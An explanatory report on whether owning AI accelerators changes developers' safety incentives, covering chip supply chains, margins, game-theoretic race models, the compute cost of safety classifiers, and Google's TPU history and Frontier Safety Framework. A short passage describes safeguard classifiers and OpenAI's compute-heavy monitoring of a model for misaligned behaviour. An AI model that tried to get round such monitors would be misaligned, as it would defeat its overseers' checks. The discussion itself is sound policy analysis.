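# How Owning AI Chips Changes AI Developers' Incentives on Safety

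## What vertical integration means for an AI developer

An AI accelerator is a chip that does the arithmetic of AI models far faster than an ordinary processor. AI developers use accelerators for training, which computes a model's parameters, and for inference, which runs the finished model to answer requests. Most accelerators are GPUs, the general-purpose kind that Nvidia sells on the open market. But some developers design chips around their own models. Google has done this since 2013 with its Tensor Processing Unit, or TPU, and OpenAI unveiled its first chip in June 2026.

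Vertical integration means that one company controls successive stages of production, here chips, data centres and models. Competition authorities study it mostly for its effect on prices and rivals, but it may also matter for safety. Checking a new model for dangerous abilities takes accelerators, staff and time. Anything that changes the price of accelerators, or the cost of leaving them idle, could therefore change how much checking a company is willing to do, though it is not obvious in which direction. *On Labs and Fabs* (Aguirre, 2024) profiled 25 companies that make chips, run data centres or train models, and concluded that the link between integration and safety is still unclear.

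### From chip design to finished products

The chain starts with design, in which engineers work out a chip's circuits and layout. *Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Jackson and Hogg, 2025), a background note for the OECD (an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries), says design takes thousands of engineers and hundreds of millions of dollars. It also says Nvidia held over 80% of the market for GPUs that run AI, with AMD its most direct rival. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta design custom chips, meaning accelerators for one company's own workloads.

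None of these companies makes its own accelerators. They send their designs to a foundry, a factory that manufactures chips for other firms. The foundry is nearly always TSMC in Taiwan, whose management said in 2024 that 99% of the world's AI accelerators used its technology. TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only supplier of the machines that print the finest circuit patterns. An accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. SK Hynix has over half of that market, and Samsung and Micron have most of the rest.

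Finished accelerators go into data centres. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold more than 60% of the cloud market, in which companies rent out computing capacity, while Oracle and specialists such as CoreWeave rent out accelerators on a smaller scale. Frontier developers, or labs, are at the end of the chain. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and a few others train models that are as capable as the best available, or nearly so. They turn these models into chatbots, coding tools and search features, or sell access to companies that do.

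The market for models is much more crowded than the market for chips. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) counts 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. Over three years, the number of developers offering the best performance at some price rose from 2 to 8, and developers typically stayed in that group for only a few months. A lab therefore buys from a few powerful suppliers and competes with many other developers, and this uncomfortable position explains much of the interest in chips.

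*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) describes the supply chain as a network in which companies often hold several roles at once. It is based on relationships between some 9,700 organisations, extracted from over 13,000 public documents, the latest from October 2026. For example, Nvidia's newest system is shipping to Google's cloud, which also rents out Google's competing TPUs, and Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to a summary of a company filing (secwatch.observer, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY*, 2026).

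### Owning, designing, contracting

Google owns chip designs, a cloud business and a frontier AI lab. In Aguirre's table of the industry in May 2024, its parent Alphabet was the only company at the frontier in all three. Amazon and Microsoft had cloud businesses and some of the other pieces, but their chips lagged. Google is still only partly integrated, since it owns no advanced foundry, makes no memory and buys from Nvidia.

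OpenAI, by contrast, designs a chip but leaves the stages between chip and model to other companies. It developed Jalapeño, an accelerator for inference only, with the American chip company Broadcom, and says the work took nine months from design to production. Partners such as Microsoft own the data centres, and the first installations are due at the end of 2026, the news agency ANI reported in *OpenAI, Broadcom Launch Jalapeno AI Chip for LLM Inference* (2026).

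Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has relied on contracts and shareholdings. Amazon invested a further $4 billion in Anthropic in November 2024, and Anthropic named Amazon's cloud its primary training partner. Alphabet, Google's parent company, also holds a stake. Aguirre calls such ties quasi-integration, meaning a minority shareholding, an exclusive contract for a key input, or both. According to an OECD summary, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission, the competition regulator, found in a 2025 report that these partnerships give cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that nobody else has. Amazon and Google also build their own models, so they are Anthropic's competitors as well as its suppliers and shareholders.

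The three companies differ in how much control they have over their chips. Google can reassign its chips by an internal order. OpenAI can choose what its chip does but needs partners to make and house it, and Anthropic has to negotiate. These distinctions aren't sharp, though. OpenAI also has share deals, such as the option in its 2025 supply agreement with AMD to acquire 10% of AMD's stock. *Broadcom Q3 Results* (Millward, 2026) reports that Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are both becoming hyperscalers, or operators of the very largest data centres.

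### What the supplier's margin is worth

Gross margin is the share of a product's price that is left after subtracting the cost of making it. A chip that costs $1 to make and sells for $4 has a gross margin of (4 − 1) / 4, or 75%. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8% on revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, so its average price was 3.97 times its production cost. At the 71–72% margin it forecast for the following quarter, the multiple would fall to about 3.5.

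Nvidia sold $60.1 billion of hardware to hyperscale customers in that quarter. If it earned its average margin on those sales, the customers paid about $45 billion more than the hardware cost to make.

A buyer that designs its own chip keeps part of that difference. Suppose a GPU costs $10,000 to make and sells for $40,000. A custom chip might cost the same $10,000 to make, most of it going to the foundry and the memory maker, plus another $10,000 to a design partner such as Broadcom. The buyer then saves $20,000 on each chip. Against this it has to set the fixed cost of design, say $500 million, which it recovers after 25,000 chips. At a million chips it is $19.5 billion ahead. (All these numbers except the ratio of 4 to 1 are invented, but the shape of the calculation is general.)

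Two things can erase the savings. The first is low volume. Nvidia's operating expenses, which include research and development, were only about 8% of revenue in the same quarter, because it spreads them over customers everywhere. A developer designing for itself has one customer, and since a new generation of accelerators arrives every year or two, it has to recover the design cost quickly and then pay it again. The second is poor performance. If the custom chip does half the work of the GPU, the developer needs two of them at $20,000 each and saves nothing, before counting the extra electricity. Performance depends on software as much as hardware. Nvidia's CUDA, the programming tools that most AI developers already use, took years to build, and a new chip starts without an equivalent.

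A developer that designs its own chips still has to compete for fabrication capacity and memory. Nvidia's supply commitments had reached $390 billion by November 2026, and Tan told analysts that Broadcom's forecast reflected tight supply and the availability of data-centre sites.

Renting adds another margin. If a cloud company buys the chip for 4 and wants a 20% gross margin on the hardware, it must charge 5 over the chip's life. The developer then pays 5 to rent a chip that cost 1 to make, and decides how much compute (processing capacity) to use as though each unit cost 5 to make. Economists call this stacking of margins double marginalisation, and Jackson and Hogg count its removal among the benefits of integration.

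Yet a company that makes its chips cheaply may still give up income by using them. If accelerators are scarce and outsiders would pay 5 to rent one, a company that gives the chip to its own safety researchers forgoes the 5. Only a captive chip, a custom chip that its owner neither sells nor rents to outsiders, avoids this loss, though other teams inside the company will still want it.

The other reason to integrate is dependence, which takes three forms. One is hold-up, where one side has made an investment that is worth little outside the relationship and the other side uses this to demand better terms. A developer that has spent a year fitting its training software to one supplier's chip is exposed to hold-up when the contract comes up for renewal.

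Lock-in is the difficulty and expense of switching to another supplier once software, staff and contracts fit the current one. The OECD's *Executive Summary of the Roundtable on Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2026) reports that participants in a December 2025 meeting of competition officials named recoding, new technical skills, long-term cloud credits and charges for moving data as sources of lock-in. A developer with a custom chip still faces lock-in, because it depends on its own past choices and a design partner instead of Nvidia.

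Foreclosure occurs when a company that controls something its competitors need refuses, delays or worsens their supply. The Federal Trade Commission feared this when Nvidia tried to buy Arm, whose chip designs Nvidia's competitors also license, and the purchase fell through. A company that forecloses loses sales at first, but Jackson and Hogg point out that in a fast-moving market it can gain more later from weakened rivals. During a shortage, a company can achieve much the same effect without refusing anyone outright by serving its own projects first.

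### Incentives around safety

An incentive is what a company stands to gain or lose by a choice. Incentives differ from values, and people fairly often act against their incentives. An AI developer's main choices affecting safety are how much money and compute to give safety research, how long to test a finished model before release, whether to pause training or withhold a model when tests go badly, and whether to let outsiders check its work. Outsiders can do this through an audit, in which they examine the system directly, or through reproduction, in which they obtain the same result independently. All of these measures cost something, and the extra cost or lost performance from making a system safe is usually called the safety tax.

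Owning chips could change these choices by four routes. These routes are hard to tell apart from the outside because only a handful of companies train frontier models, and they differ in wealth, age and founding purpose as well as in hardware. A chip owner's good safety record may therefore have causes other than its chips.

Vertical integration affects safety most directly through cost. A developer that no longer pays a supplier's margin can do more safety research for the same money, but it can also do more of everything else, including larger training runs whose results then need more testing. How it uses the saving may depend on how close the race is, which is the subject of the formal model of compute prices in the next section.

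Owning chips may change the competitive pressure on an AI developer. Vipra and Korinek (2023) argue in *Market concentration implications of foundation models* that competition might push developers to release products sooner and invest less in safety research, whereas a concentrated market may let them take more account of the risks they create. By that reasoning, a chip owner with a secure cost advantage has room to be careful. But it could equally use the advantage to move faster, or sell its chips to competitors and so help them keep competing.

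A pause leaves accelerators idle, and the cost depends on how the developer gets its computing capacity. A developer that rents by the month can stop paying, while one with a take-or-pay contract must pay whether or not it uses the capacity. An owner has already spent the money. If it runs a cloud business, it can rent the idle machines to someone else, but it cannot do this with a captive chip, which is used only in-house. Owning chips could therefore make a pause more or less expensive, depending on the developer's alternatives. Separate suppliers may also be able to slow a developer that will not slow itself.

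Outside access is the least studied of the four. If a model runs on a chip that nobody else can rent, outsiders cannot rerun it under the developer's own conditions. Much of the difficulty would remain on ordinary GPUs, though. In *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, Marciniak (2026) observes that research groups without industrial-scale compute may be unable to reproduce or challenge claims about frontier systems, whoever makes the chips. Aguirre expects integration to make less information public, but thinks integrated companies may be better able to meet strict privacy and cybersecurity standards. A company that controls both the chip and the server around it could, in principle, build machines that give outsiders technical proof of what software is running. It could also use that control to restrict outside access.

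## A race model of cheaper compute and safety spending

How a developer uses cheaper compute depends partly on what its competitors do, so researchers study the problem with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so taking more precautions puts a team further behind, and the winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The paper finds the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team gains by changing its own choice alone. If no team knows its own or any rival's capability, dropping all precautions offsets the largest possible gap in capability, and each team considers a rival's success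 as bad as a disaster, then the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If teams consider a rival's success only half as bad as a disaster, two teams take full precautions. The price of compute has no effect in this model because capabilities are assigned at random and teams can't buy more.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) include the price of compute in their race model in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*. They had in mind a government or cloud provider that could offer some developers a discount, but a developer that designs its own chips also pays less for compute than its rivals.

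### Performance, safety and the prize

Each player buys compute at a price r per unit and divides it into X_p, which goes to performance, and X_s, which goes to safety. Two equations turn compute into results:

p = B · X_p^β

s = A · X_s^α · p^(−θ)

In the first equation, p is the system's performance, B is the player's skill at turning compute into performance, and β is how strongly performance responds to more compute. If β is 0.5, a player needs four times the compute to double performance. Jensen and colleagues chose this form because performance tends to follow it in experiments on neural networks. They assumed that safety follows a similar law, with A in place of B and α in place of β, though they had much less evidence for it.

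When θ is positive, the last term, p^(−θ), makes a stronger system harder to keep safe. At θ = 1, doubling performance halves s. At θ = 0, performance has no effect on safety. A negative θ makes better systems safer, as might happen with self-driving cars if buyers only want safe ones. θ measures the safety tax, a term the alignment researcher Paul Christiano used in 2019.

The quantity s is a player's odds of avoiding a disaster, so the probability of avoiding one is s / (1 + s). Odds of 9 to 1 are a 90% chance. In the main version of the model, every player can cause a disaster, and σ is the probability that none does. For two players with odds of 9 to 1, σ is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. In an alternative version, only the winner can cause a disaster.

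A player wins with probability q, its own performance divided by the sum of everyone's. The winner gets a prize worth 1 and the losers get nothing. After a disaster nobody gets the prize and each player pays a cost d. A player's expected payoff is therefore:

u = σ · q − (1 − σ) · d − r · (X_s + X_p)

The trouble arises because extra performance wins the player a bigger share of the prize from its rivals, while the added risk of disaster falls on everyone. The player counts only its own loss from that risk.

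### Cheaper compute for everyone

Their first claim is that, among identical players, a higher price makes a safe outcome more likely if and only if θ is greater than α/β. To see why, put the first equation into the second:

s = (A / B^θ) · X_s^α · X_p^(−θβ)

If a player multiplies both kinds of compute by the same factor c, its safety changes by a factor of c^(α − θβ). When θ is greater than α/β, the exponent is negative, so scaling up both kinds in proportion makes the player less safe. Cheaper compute encourages this scaling up, and more expensive compute encourages scaling down.

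If α = β = 0.5, the threshold is θ = 1. At θ = 1.5, doubling both inputs multiplies s by 2^(−0.25), or 0.84. For a player with a 90% chance of avoiding disaster, this lowers the odds from 9 to 7.6 and the chance to about 88%. At θ = 0.5, the factor is 2^0.25, or 1.19, and the chance rises to about 91%. These changes are small, but compute keeps getting cheaper for years. A hundredfold increase in both inputs at θ = 1.5 would lower the chance from 90% to 74%.

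The player could avoid the loss by using more of its compute for safety. At θ = 1.5, doubling performance compute cuts s by a factor of 2^0.75. Because s grows with the square root of safety compute, the player needs 2^1.5, or 2.83, times as much safety compute to restore s. At θ = 0.5, it needs 1.41 times as much.

In a race between identical players, the best ratio of safety compute to performance compute rises as s falls. This shift softens the effect of a price cut but can't reverse it. Suppose two players each start with 9 to 1 odds of safety, and a disaster costs each of them half the value of the prize. At θ = 1.5, halving the price for both lowers the joint chance of safety from 81% to 79.9%. Doubling all inputs without changing the ratio would lower it to 78%.

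### A discount for one player

Chip ownership usually lowers the price of compute for one developer but not for its rivals. The second claim covers an extreme version of this. If a disaster harms the players at all, a low enough price for one player brings the chance of a safe outcome arbitrarily close to 100%. That player's rivals can no longer compete, so it doesn't have to hurry and can put its cheap compute into safety.

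A moderate discount may do nothing of the sort. The table continues the example above, with α = β = 0.5 and a starting chance of 81% that neither player causes a disaster. (The starting odds and the disaster cost are invented.)

| | One player pays half | Both players pay half |
|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.5 | 82.0% | 82.8% |
| θ = 1.5 | 80.7% | 79.9% |

At θ = 0.5, the player with the discount becomes safer, while its rival gives up a little safety to keep up. At θ = 1.5, both become a little less safe, and the discount mainly raises its recipient's chance of winning from 50% to 56%.

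At θ = 1.5, the joint chance is 80.7% when one player pays a quarter of its rival's price, and only about 85% when it pays a hundredth. Nvidia's average price is about four times its production cost, so a developer that avoided the whole margin and paid nothing for design would pay about a quarter of Nvidia's price. On these numbers, the discount from owning chips is far too small to make a race safe. The next section covers Google's actual saving.

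The discount may also be smaller than it looks, because the model depends on the cost of using one more unit of compute. For an owner that could rent out its chips, that cost is the rent it gives up.

The third claim is about players with different skill. Jensen and colleagues gave one player twice the other's B, then let one or both buy compute at half price. When every player can cause a disaster and θ is low, helping the more skilled player is worse than helping its competitor, because a wider gap pushes the weaker player to skimp on safety. When θ is moderately high, helping the skilled player is better because it then feels less pressure. When θ is higher still, giving nobody a discount is safest. If only the winner can cause a disaster, helping the skilled player is better than helping its competitor whenever θ is above −1.

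Google fits the description of a skilled player with cheap compute, and any lab rich enough to design a chip might too. So the direction of the effect depends on θ, which nobody has measured.

The fourth claim only partly supports the idea that the discount does good when it goes to a careful developer. Jensen and colleagues count a player as safety-conscious if it believes that A is low, meaning that safety is expensive. If only the winner can cause a disaster and the players' beliefs are far enough apart, it is better to help the safety-conscious player. If their beliefs differ only somewhat, helping that player can reduce safety. The claim fails when every player can cause a disaster.

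When safety-consciousness in the race model means fear of a disaster's cost, it is often better to help the less careful player, because a careless player cuts safety more than a careful one when it falls behind.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides a little evidence that falling behind matters. It reports that human players in a short, stylised race chose unsafe development more often when they were behind. The finding comes from exploratory analysis that was not registered in advance, and the risk in the game fell only on the player who took it, not on everybody.

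### What the model assumes

The equations are too complicated to solve on paper, so Jensen and colleagues computed the equilibrium numerically at selected parameter values and accepted a claim if it held at all of them. They call the results robust observations rather than proofs. Readers can check the scaling argument behind the first claim by hand, but the claims about unequal players depend more on which values they tried.

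They also assume a fixed prize, so performance determines who wins it but not how much it is worth. In reality, a stronger model sells more subscriptions whether or not it is ahead, and its developer may want powerful AI sooner for its own sake. A dominant player would then still have a reason to spend on performance after its rivals had dropped away, and Jensen and colleagues concede that the second claim would no longer strictly hold.

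Players in the model choose once, at the same time, and cannot enter the race, leave it or wait. These limits matter for chip owners because cheap compute might keep a weak developer in the race or drive one out, and because pausing is one of a developer's main safety measures.

As evidence about θ, Jensen and colleagues cite Bai and colleagues (2022), who found that models trained to be helpful and models trained to be harmless improve at a similar rate as they grow. This suggests that cheap compute needn't hurt safety, at least for this kind of training, but it is weak evidence about systems that could cause a disaster. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's researchers expect safer designs to perform somewhat worse, though they think some might improve both safety and performance. They recommend measuring the performance loss in conditions close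 to real use and improving the safe designs until it shrinks. A lab that succeeded would lower θ, and the gain would last whatever chips it used.

### A safeguard's share of compute

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are smaller models that monitor conversations with Claude and block help with, for example, chemical weapons. Anthropic says the first version added 23.7% to compute costs. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimated this by counting the tokens (small pieces of text) that each classifier would read and write for 1,000 exchanges sampled from real traffic.

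Suppose a developer spends $100 million a year answering users, and its first classifiers add $23.7 million. If the developer halves its chip costs, answering users costs $50 million and the classifiers cost $11.85 million, so the overhead is still 23.7%. For a developer with a limited number of chips, the lost capacity matters more than the dollar cost, because the same chips answer about 19% fewer requests with the classifiers running. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that its compute is "a single, fungible pool" and that demand has historically exceeded it. Under those conditions, a safeguard competes with paying customers for compute, however cheap the chips were.

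Better design reduced the share. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports the overhead of later systems relative to the first, which it sets at 100. A classifier that read questions and answers together scored 150. Putting a small classifier in front of a large one brought this down to 27.8, and the final system reached 3.5. The final system uses a probe, a simple calculation on numbers that Claude has already produced while writing its answer, and passes only about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. Anthropic puts the added compute at roughly 1%, which is consistent with 3.5% of the first system's 23.7%, or 0.8%. In the example above, the redesign would cut the cost of the classifiers by nearly $23 million at the old chip price, about twice as much as halving chip costs did.

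In the model's terms, the redesign raised A, the safety a player gets from a given amount of compute, while cheaper chips lower r. But the 1% figure is for a filter that covers a narrow class of dangerous requests. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, cites OpenAI's statement that monitoring its Astra model for misaligned behaviour whenever outside users have it operate tools takes significant compute. So the price of compute probably still matters for safeguards that have to reason about what a model is doing.

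Some safety work may not scale with the amount of compute. In Gan's allocation model, the pace of safety research depends on its share of compute, not the total. More compute for everyone then speeds up capability research but not safety research, which is close to the case where cheap compute does harm.

### Later models

In other race models, extra resources can also make a race safer or more dangerous, but different factors decide which. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide resources between speed and safety. More resources per firm always bring powerful AI sooner. With few firms, they can also make the race safer, but their effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses beyond a critical number of firms, where firms keep racing even though they expect the result to leave them worse off. According to the University of Chicago's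 *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. That advice doesn't depend on θ. If the model is right, the same chip advantage could be harmless in a race of two or three firms and harmful in a crowded one.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how three racing labs respond when safety research becomes more productive. In its illustrative scenario, which is not a forecast, the chance of catastrophe starts at 75%. If safety research becomes 25% more productive and the labs don't change speed, the chance falls to 63%. But the labs respond by raising the share of compute they put into capability research from 50% to 61%, and the chance ends up at 66%. Their response cancels about a quarter of the gain, which weakens the hope that better safeguards alone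 would be enough.

By the same model's formula for arrival dates, a lab with twice its rivals' compute would finish in about 14.4 months instead of 18. Alternatively, it could halve the share of its compute it uses for capability research, finish at the same time as its rivals, and have a quarter of its compute free for safety. But each month of lead improves its odds against a rival by about 8%, and a lab that chooses the second option gives up that advantage.

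Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, allow for pauses, which the 2023 model leaves out. Two firms choose their speed from moment to moment, while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Whenever the leader gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms face a risk of disaster. If the danger is low, the only equilibrium is for both to race. If it is high, the only one that survives is for both to hold back, and in between either can happen. Faster safety progress makes restraint easier to sustain. If firms can advance in secret, restraint is harder to sustain because one can build up a lead before its rival can respond.

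Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that the advantage of moving first can make firms deploy too early, but also that too few firms may enter because some wait for others to run the experiments. Cheap compute that lets another developer enter could therefore be beneficial or dangerous.

Competition may even improve safety when the risk is an ordinary failure, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider selling to several competing businesses. The businesses bear the cost of errors, and competition generally leads them to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The provider may invest too little, because its customers keep part of the benefit. The paper leaves out catastrophic risks, where the race models predict the most trouble.

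Neither Tsoy nor Fudenberg and Koh account for the cost of hardware left unused during a pause. Fudenberg and Koh assume that development has no direct cost, so a firm that stops loses ground to its rival but pays nothing for idle chips, whereas a developer with a take-or-pay contract would still have to pay for them.

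## Google's TPU and Google's safety practice, 2013 to 2026

It is unclear from the race models whether cheap compute makes a developer safer. Google has had its own accelerators for longer than any other frontier developer, so its record is a good place to check whether owning chips improves safety.

### A chip for voice search

Google's engineers had discussed putting special chips in their data centres since 2006, but the few programs that could have used them ran almost for free on spare servers. They changed their minds in 2013 because of a forecast that Google would have to double its data centres if people used voice search for three minutes a day and neural networks did the speech recognition.

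According to *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017), Google then started an urgent project to build an inference chip with ten times the performance of a GPU for the same money, while buying ordinary GPUs for training. The team designed, checked, built and installed the chip in 15 months, and Google has used it since 2015.

Most of the work in running a neural network is multiplying inputs by weights, the numbers the network learned in training, and adding up the products. The first TPU does this in a grid of 256 by 256 multipliers. The weights are loaded first, then each input enters at the left edge and moves across the grid, so the chip reads it from memory once and uses it up to 256 times. This saves a lot of power, because reading memory takes far more energy than arithmetic. The engineers also rounded the weights to small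 whole numbers, which are usually accurate enough for running a trained network, and left out the circuits that ordinary processors use to predict what work is coming next.

Jouppi and colleagues tested the TPU against an Intel CPU (an ordinary server processor) and Nvidia's K80 GPU on six programs that represented 95% of Google's inference work. Weighted by how much Google used each program, the TPU was 15 times as fast as the GPU and 29 times as fast as the CPU. Much of the gain came from predictable timing. One program had to answer 99% of requests within about 7 milliseconds, and under that limit the TPU reached 80% of its maximum throughput, compared with 37% for the GPU. TPU servers also did 14 to 16 times as much work per watt as GPU servers.

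Results varied widely around these averages, though. The TPU was 60 times as fast as the GPU on one program and no faster on another. Its memory was too slow for four of the six programs, which the team attributed partly to the rushed schedule. The comparison also excludes chip prices, which Google kept secret, so Jouppi and colleagues used work per watt as a substitute for cost.

### Eight generations

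The first TPU could only run finished models. The second, in 2017, could also train them, and Google began linking the chips into large groups. It opened TPUs to cloud customers in 2018, so Google was no longer their only user, although most of them still did Google's own work.

*TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025), an analysis by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, gives three reasons why TPUs lagged behind Nvidia's best GPUs on paper for years. Google preferred reliable chips to chips that ran at their limit. Until 2023, its main AI workload was choosing search results and advertisements, which needs less arithmetic for each piece of data than a language model does. Google was also the main customer for its own chips, so it had little reason to pursue impressive specifications.

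Google changed the TPU's design to suit language models. The sixth generation, Trillium, had twice the peak speed of its predecessor on the same manufacturing process, mostly because Google made each grid of multipliers four times as large. It came close to Nvidia's H100 in arithmetic speed, but it arrived two years later and had much less memory. The seventh generation, Ironwood, is within about 10% of Nvidia's GB200 in peak arithmetic speed and memory speed, and reached customers about a year after the GB200 did.

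In April 2026 Google split its TPU line into the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for inference (Vahdat, *Our eighth generation TPUs*). Quartz (2026) reports that Google designed them with Google DeepMind, and gives the growth of AI agents as a reason for the split, since training and inference increasingly need different hardware. The 8t is about 2.8 times as powerful as Ironwood, according to ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps*. Both chips exchange data with neighbouring chips twice as fast as before, can work with 4-bit numbers, and now run alongside Google's own general-purpose processors instead of Intel's or AMD's (heise online, *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators*). Google has since added two more systems, one of them for confidential inference (Google Cloud, *Tensor Processing Units*).

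### The software and the network

A TPU depends on its software more than most chips do. An ordinary processor has caches, small memories that automatically keep recently used data nearby. The first TPU had none, so its software had to specify in advance what data to load and when.

Google researchers today typically write models in JAX, a Python library for numerical computing. JAX records the operations in the code and passes them to XLA, a compiler that turns them into TPU instructions. XLA merges steps that can run together, plans how data moves in and out of memory, and can divide the work among many chips.

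Jouppi and colleagues give an example of why the fit matters. One of their programs used a table of 600 by 600 weights. A grid of 256 by 256 processes it in nine tiles, which takes 18 microseconds. A grid of 512 by 512 needs only four tiles, but each takes four times as long, for a total of 32 microseconds, because much of the larger grid sits empty. Google employs both engineers who can choose the grid's size to suit the models they know are coming and researchers who know the grid and can choose the sizes of their tables to suit it.

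Ironwood chips are connected in a three-dimensional torus, a grid in which each chip has direct links to six neighbours and the edges wrap around. Because the layout is known in advance, the compiler can plan the traffic between chips as well as the arithmetic on them. Patel and colleagues consider Google's links between chips the only real rival to Nvidia's. They also say that Google trained every version of Gemini, its main model family, up to and including Gemini 3, entirely on TPUs.

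Outsiders get less out of the chips than Google does. Peddie recalls in *Google TPUs are becoming a market product* that early TPUs worked mainly with Google's TensorFlow software and only later gave more direct support to PyTorch, which most other AI researchers use. Patel and colleagues complained in November 2025 that Google had still not published the code of its TPU compiler and kept its best internal tools to itself.

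### What a TPU costs

Google does not publish the cost of a TPU, so the best available figures are estimates. Patel and colleagues estimate that the total cost of ownership, meaning the price of the hardware plus the cost of housing and running it, is about 44% lower for Google with an Ironwood chip than with a GB200. Outside customers who rent Ironwood from Google pay up to 30% less than for a GB200, because Google adds a margin.

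The saving is smaller than one might expect from Nvidia's gross margin, because Google buys its TPUs through Broadcom, which also takes a large margin. The comparison is also per chip, and Ironwood has about 10% less peak performance, so Google's saving per unit of peak arithmetic is 38% (0.56 / 0.9 = 0.62), and an outsider's is 22%.

Real programs never reach a chip's peak performance. As a rule of thumb, Patel and colleagues assume that training on Nvidia's GPUs reaches 30% of it. If an outside team reached only 25% on TPUs, its saving would shrink to 7%. At 35%, it would save a third. Patel and colleagues expect skilled teams such as Anthropic's to do better on TPUs than on GPUs, but a team without experienced TPU engineers might save nothing.

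These figures come from SemiAnalysis's model of the supply chain, not from Google's accounts. The firm also sells research to investors and had been predicting the TPU's success for years, so it isn't disinterested. Google's own numbers are more flattering. IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies* quotes Thomas Kurian, head of Google's cloud business, telling investors in September 2026 that Google offers 2.7 times better price-performance for training and 80% better for inference. That would cut the cost of the same training by 63%, but it's unclear from the quotation what Kurian was comparing Google's offering with.

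None of these estimates shows how many chips Google must make before designing its own pays off, but a rough calculation can. Patel and colleagues put the price of 400,000 Ironwoods, in finished racks, at about $10 billion, or $25,000 each. If power, buildings and upkeep add $10,000 over the chip's life, an outsider's total is $35,000 per chip. If that is 30% below the cost of a GB200, the GB200 costs $50,000, and Google's own cost for an Ironwood is 44% below the GB200's, or $28,000.

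Each Ironwood does the work of 0.9 of a GB200, which would have cost $45,000, so Google saves $17,000 per chip. Now assume that Google spends $2 billion of its own on designing a generation and writing its software. It breaks even after about 118,000 chips. At a million chips the design adds only $2,000 to the cost of each, and Google is $15 billion ahead. At 50,000 chips the design adds $40,000 each, and Google would have done better to buy from Nvidia. (The $10,000 and the $2 billion are assumptions, and the calculation mixes a sale price with a rental discount, so it gives only a rough idea of the scale.)

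Google's need to make chips in volume explains much of what it has done since. Four systems in one year means four sets of design costs, even if the chips share many parts. Renting and selling TPUs to other companies, including rivals, helps spread those costs over more chips.

In the race model, a 50% discount for one player changed the chance of avoiding a disaster by at most one percentage point in either direction. Google's estimated discount is slightly smaller, and it shrinks further once Google counts the rent it gives up on the chips it uses. In late 2025 the price of chips wasn't Google's main constraint. Patel and colleagues say Google was short of electrical power, and that its contracts with new data-centre suppliers could take three years to sign. Under those conditions, a safety team that needs more machines has to take them from other users, however little the machines cost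 to make.

### The Frontier Safety Framework

Google's main promise on dangerous AI is its Frontier Safety Framework, a set of rules for testing models and deciding whether to release them. The framework centers on critical capability levels (CCLs), the minimum capabilities a model would need to open a path to severe harm. One CCL covers models that would give real help with high-impact cyberattacks.

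Google runs early warning evaluations on a new frontier model before its first external release. It sets an alert threshold somewhat below each CCL, so that a model triggers the alert before it reaches the CCL. If a model does reach a CCL, its developers must write a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that they have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. An internal body must accept the safety case before release.

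Version 1.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in May 2024, covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. In February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added recommended security levels for each critical capability level (CCL) to prevent theft of model weights. In September 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) introduced a CCL for harmful manipulation and extended safety-case reviews to large-scale use inside Google of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Version 3.1, from April 2026, added tracked capability levels for less extreme risks and raised the recommended protection for models that could be misused, with extra measures against insiders and well-funded criminal groups. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, treats these as version 3.1's two main changes.

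Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) allows Google to consider what other companies have already released when it judges whether a model is safe enough to release. If a rival's public model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards, Google may conclude that its own release adds little risk. Google also says that its recommended security levels will have limited social value unless the whole field adopts them. It rejects stronger protection against theft for models with dangerous cyber abilities partly because of the "costs to innovation".

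The argument about added risk is partly sound, but it lets the least careful frontier developer lower Google's safety standard. Competition probably explains the clause better than Google's chips do, since OpenAI adopted a similar one in April 2025, more than a year before it unveiled a chip. A company with a secure cost advantage might be expected to need such a clause less. Once a model reaches a CCL, Google can also continue developing it without the safeguards it requires for release, provided it considers the model's weights secure enough. The framework sets no minimum share of compute for safety work.

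It also sets no date for publishing the test results, which was the subject of the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google has to run the tests before a release, but if a model poses a serious unmitigated risk, Google only "aims" to share information with governments.

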